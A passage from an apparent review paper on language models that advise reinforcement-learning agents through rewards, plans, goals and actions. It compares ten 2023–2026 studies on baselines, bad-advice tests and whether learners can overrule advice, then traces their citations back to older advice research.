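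The averages suggest that the need for checking depends on the task as well as the model. DeepSeek hardly needed it on DoorKey, where there was almost nothing left to gain, but its single attempts on KeyCorridor often failed. Opus did best overall, yet the results of its first attempts on KeyCorridor still had a standard deviation of 21.8 points. These averages can't show whether a particular reward function from either model is a good one. A probe run of 500 episodes, a sixth the length of a full run, would expose most complete failures.

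Basic checks on the code also remained useful, because they take only a moment and catch errors that could waste a training run. Haiku and Opus produced no invalid reward functions in this experiment, but the validator rejected 29 of DeepSeek's attempted rewrites. It found no usable function in 14 of them, and 11 imported modules that the instructions prohibited.

Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Kadkol and Wong still had to correct Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly on their hardest task. Shihab and colleagues found that a larger advisor hardly changed the gain on GoToObj, but both of their advisors are small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about the best models.

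### What ten papers tested

The next table compares ten papers from 2023 to 2026, all discussed in earlier sections. Together they cover every form of advice, and their experiments are clear enough to answer all three questions. In a bad-advice test here, researchers gave the learner advice they had deliberately made worse.

| Paper | Advice | Learner without advice for comparison | Bad-advice test | Could the learner overrule or fade the advice? |
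|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Goals, 2023 | Yes | No wrong goals, but a weaker prompt and faulty descriptions | Only after the practice phase |
| Ma and colleagues | Rewards, 2023 | Yes | No | No, but the search discarded poor rewards |
| Nottingham and colleagues | Plans, 2023 | Yes | Yes, missing and false requirements | Yes |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Plans, 2024 | Yes | Incomplete plans | Yes, through shaping based on potentials |
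| Hounwanou and colleagues | Scores and plans, 2026 | In a small pilot | By calculation, without training | In theory |
| Kadkol and Wong | Actions, 2026 | Yes | Random actions | Yes, both |
| Müller and Kudenko | Scores, 2026 | Yes | Yes, up to 100% wrong answers | Yes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Goals, 2026 | Yes | Shuffled answers | Partly, through measured progress |
| Shihab and colleagues | Actions, 2026 | Yes | Yes, plausible wrong answers | Yes |
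| Wang and colleagues | Rewards, 2026 | Yes | No | No, but the loop rewrote poor rewards |

Every paper compared its method with a learner that had no language model, a comparison missing from the plan-repair experiments of Efthymiadis and colleagues. Only three papers trained learners on actively misleading advice. Five used something milder, such as random actions or incomplete plans, and two tested neither. Those two are both about reward functions, the form of advice a learner is least able to resist. Their selection and repair methods deal with the faults that language models happen to produce, but nobody knows how well they would handle subtler mistakes.

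Ten papers cannot show how common these practices are. Some are in this comparison because they tested bad advice, so the share for the whole field is probably lower than three in ten. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The table shows that such tests are feasible for goals, plans, scores and actions, and it shows where examples are missing.

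The comparison of citations covers only five of the ten papers. Wang and colleagues cite the work on potential-based shaping by Ng, Wiewiora, Devlin and their coauthors, mainly to explain that their own rewards lack its guarantee. Shihab and colleagues cite Torrey and Taylor's work on advice budgets and present their method as building on it. Ma and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Kadkol and Wong cite none of the older research on advice in their main texts. They draw on other research, including work on automated reward search, curiosity and learning from imperfect demonstrations. None of the five papers cites Maclin and Shavlik.

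A paper can use an earlier idea without citing it. Kadkol and Wong reduce the influence of advice over time, as Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues did in 2005, but present this as a change to the ordinary schedule for random exploration. Other work has a direct connection to earlier research. The papers that turn a language model's answers into potentials rely on the 1999 theorem, and Kudenko worked on repairing wrong plans a decade before testing wrong answers from a vision-language model.
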